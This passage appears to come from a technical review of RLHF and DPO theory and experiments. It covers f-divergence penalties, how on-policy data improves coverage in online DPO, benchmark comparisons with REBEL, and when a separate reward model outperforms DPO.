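Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the online theory to penalties other than the usual KL divergence, including the mixture of χ² and KL behind χPO. They prove a regret of order $\log T$ for an optimistic algorithm and, in the limit of many labels, a gap of order $1/T$ for a new sampling rule. They don't prove a guarantee for greedy sampling.

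The new rule helps to explain why greedy sampling works under KL. For a general penalty, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,h\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $h$ depends on the penalty and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Where the slope $h'$ is large, a small error in the reward changes the policy a lot, so the rule samples responses in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}h'$. It also mixes in pairs with deliberately high and low estimated rewards. Under KL, $h$ is an exponential function and equals its own slope. The first part of the rule then simply samples from the current policy, which already concentrates on the responses where reward errors matter most.

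In simulations with 10 responses and 25 features, the new rule did best and greedy sampling was competitive. Both algorithms had smaller gaps under the χ² mixture than under KL, as the theory predicts. But each penalty defines its own target policy, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the answers had higher rewards.

### How on-policy data improve their own coverage

The plain method also benefits from on-policy data, meaning comparisons of the current policy's own responses. Song and colleagues showed that such data relaxes the coverage requirement for an algorithm. Kim and colleagues track how coverage changes during training. Their algorithm is online DPO without a bonus. In each round, it trains only on the newest batch and uses the original reference policy.

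Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the best ones after round $k$. For log-linear policies, the proof gives a bound of the form

$$r_{k+1}^2=\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the batch size, $A$ collects the other constants, and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies, and $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. A better policy collects better data, which make the next policy better still.

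Suppose the starting distance is 5, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, and the batch is large enough to cut the distance to 2 in the first round. The table compares this loop with offline training that uses the same total number of labels, all collected on responses from the starting model.

| Batches labelled | Online distance | Offline distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
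| 4 | 0.014 | 1.0 |

Offline training would need about 18,000 batches to match the online result after three. But if each batch had only 16% as many labels, the bound after the first round would still be 5, and the theorem would not guarantee any progress. The first batch therefore has to be large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage. More generally, Kim and colleagues proved that offline learning can need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reduce the distance to $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial coverage coefficient. Online DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the parameters. The comparison assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the reward range bounded.

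The theory also suggests collecting large batches of labels at the start, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when the remaining errors are small and hard to measure. Kim and colleagues also designed a fixed set of responses. Mixing these half and half with on-policy responses removes the dependence on initial coverage and needs only two rounds. Computing the set requires a separate optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt, and they didn't try the method on a language model.

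### Online and offline DPO in practice

Kim and colleagues first tested online DPO by training Pythia-1.4B, a small, old model, to summarise Reddit posts. The set-up was close to that of a 2024 experiment on Google's PaLM 2 models. A 6.9B reward model supplied the labels, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. Over five runs, online DPO improved in each of its five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass through the data and then got worse. The offline model trained for five epochs on the first round's comparisons alone, so it had a fifth as many labels. The experiment shows that adding fresh labels works better than repeating old ones, but not how much on-policy responses help when both methods have the same number of labels.

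The second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model as the labeller. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. The offline column shows results after three epochs, or five for REBEL.

| Method | Offline | Online, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – |
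| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

Plain online DPO has the highest score, ahead of REBEL and the two methods that Kim and colleagues designed, but the differences among the best online results are within sampling error. Online DPO's 4.2-point lead over offline DPO is more convincing, and it came without a loss of general ability. The two models' MMLU scores differ by 0.01 points, and the online model is 0.8 points ahead on GSM8K.

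REBEL's decline after the third round has a simple theoretical explanation. REBEL penalises distance from the latest policy instead of the original reference policy, so exact updates would compound the reward's effect every round. Five rounds with the same $\beta$ would produce the same policy as one round with $\beta/5$. A calibrated version, which subtracts part of the reward already reflected in the policy, kept improving.

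The DEPO and DeepMind experiments also suggest that online training provides much of the benefit, even without an exploration bonus or active selection.

### When a separate reward model should help

The plain method includes both DPO and the two-stage pipeline, and either can perform better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) first compares them with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, measuring reward minus the KL penalty.

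| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class doesn't | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the policy class is too limited, the standard pipeline can still learn the exact reward and then find the best available policy. DPO instead selects the available policy that best predicts the preference labels, which may not be the best one, and fresh data don't always close this gap. If the reward class is too limited, the pipeline trains against a wrong reward, while DPO can still find the right policy. When both classes are limited in the same way, offline DPO and the pipeline perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both because it fits the reward on responses sampled from its own policy.

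A policy is usually harder to learn than a reward model, and a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how much reward the rest of the response is likely to earn, which also depends on how the reference model would continue.

Shi and colleagues quantify this for a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Reward learning that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, but no estimator for the DPO policy can do better than order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. They cite measurements in which 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features, the squared error of reward learning would be only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than that of DPO, ignoring constants.

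The result also depends on an estimator that searches over small sets of features, which is impractical at this scale. The practical alternative has a proven error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error, of order $d/n$, applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size it is smaller than $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The theorem therefore proves no advantage for the practical estimator. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator.

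Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with three seeds and a safety reward model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but online DPO won when the reward model or both models were limited. In the policy-only case, RLHF had a considerable advantage because it trained against the true reward and so had no estimation error. When neither model was limited, multiplying the reward by larger constants increased RLHF's lead.

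A separate test compared reward models with DPO, training each on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward models learned more from the same data, especially when pairs were few. This supports the general claim that DPO is less data-efficient, even though the sparsity theorem doesn't apply to the estimator in the test. A new method that beats DPO may therefore be no better than the two-stage pipeline.

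### Whether the unfavourable conditions occur

The argument against relying on the greedy theorem has three premises: the KL penalty is small, rewards span a wide range, and the starting model almost never writes good responses.

At the $\beta$ of 0.1 or less used in ordinary training, the theorem requires hundreds of billions of comparisons, so it can't explain why online DPO improves with tens of thousands. The method can still work with far fewer because the bound allows for the largest change in probability that the exact solution could make. Real training often stops well short of that solution because the learning rate and number of steps limit how far the policy moves. The policy is then closer to the reference and its data more useful than $\beta$ alone would suggest.

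The second premise holds for some prompts, such as questions with one correct answer. But many pairs of responses from the same policy are close in quality, and they stay close as the policy improves if both responses are always sampled from its current version. This is probably one reason random pairs are a strong baseline in online DPO.

The third premise matters most, because refitting does not help with a kind of response that never appears. This problem seems uncommon in general chat, where instruction-tuned models already write many acceptable answers and a few rounds of plain online DPO produce large gains. It is more plausible in hard mathematics and programming. In one pass over 60,000 prompts with 16 samples each, a kind of solution with a probability of one in a million would appear about once.

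The theoretical remedy is a bonus for unfamiliar responses, but DEPO's bonus barely helped on hard programming problems. Resets, which start the model from partial solutions, address the problem more directly, but someone has to supply those solutions.

Reward regression, which the Kimi models reportedly use, takes the reward model's scores as they are, so its use there is also not evidence for optimism or pessimism.
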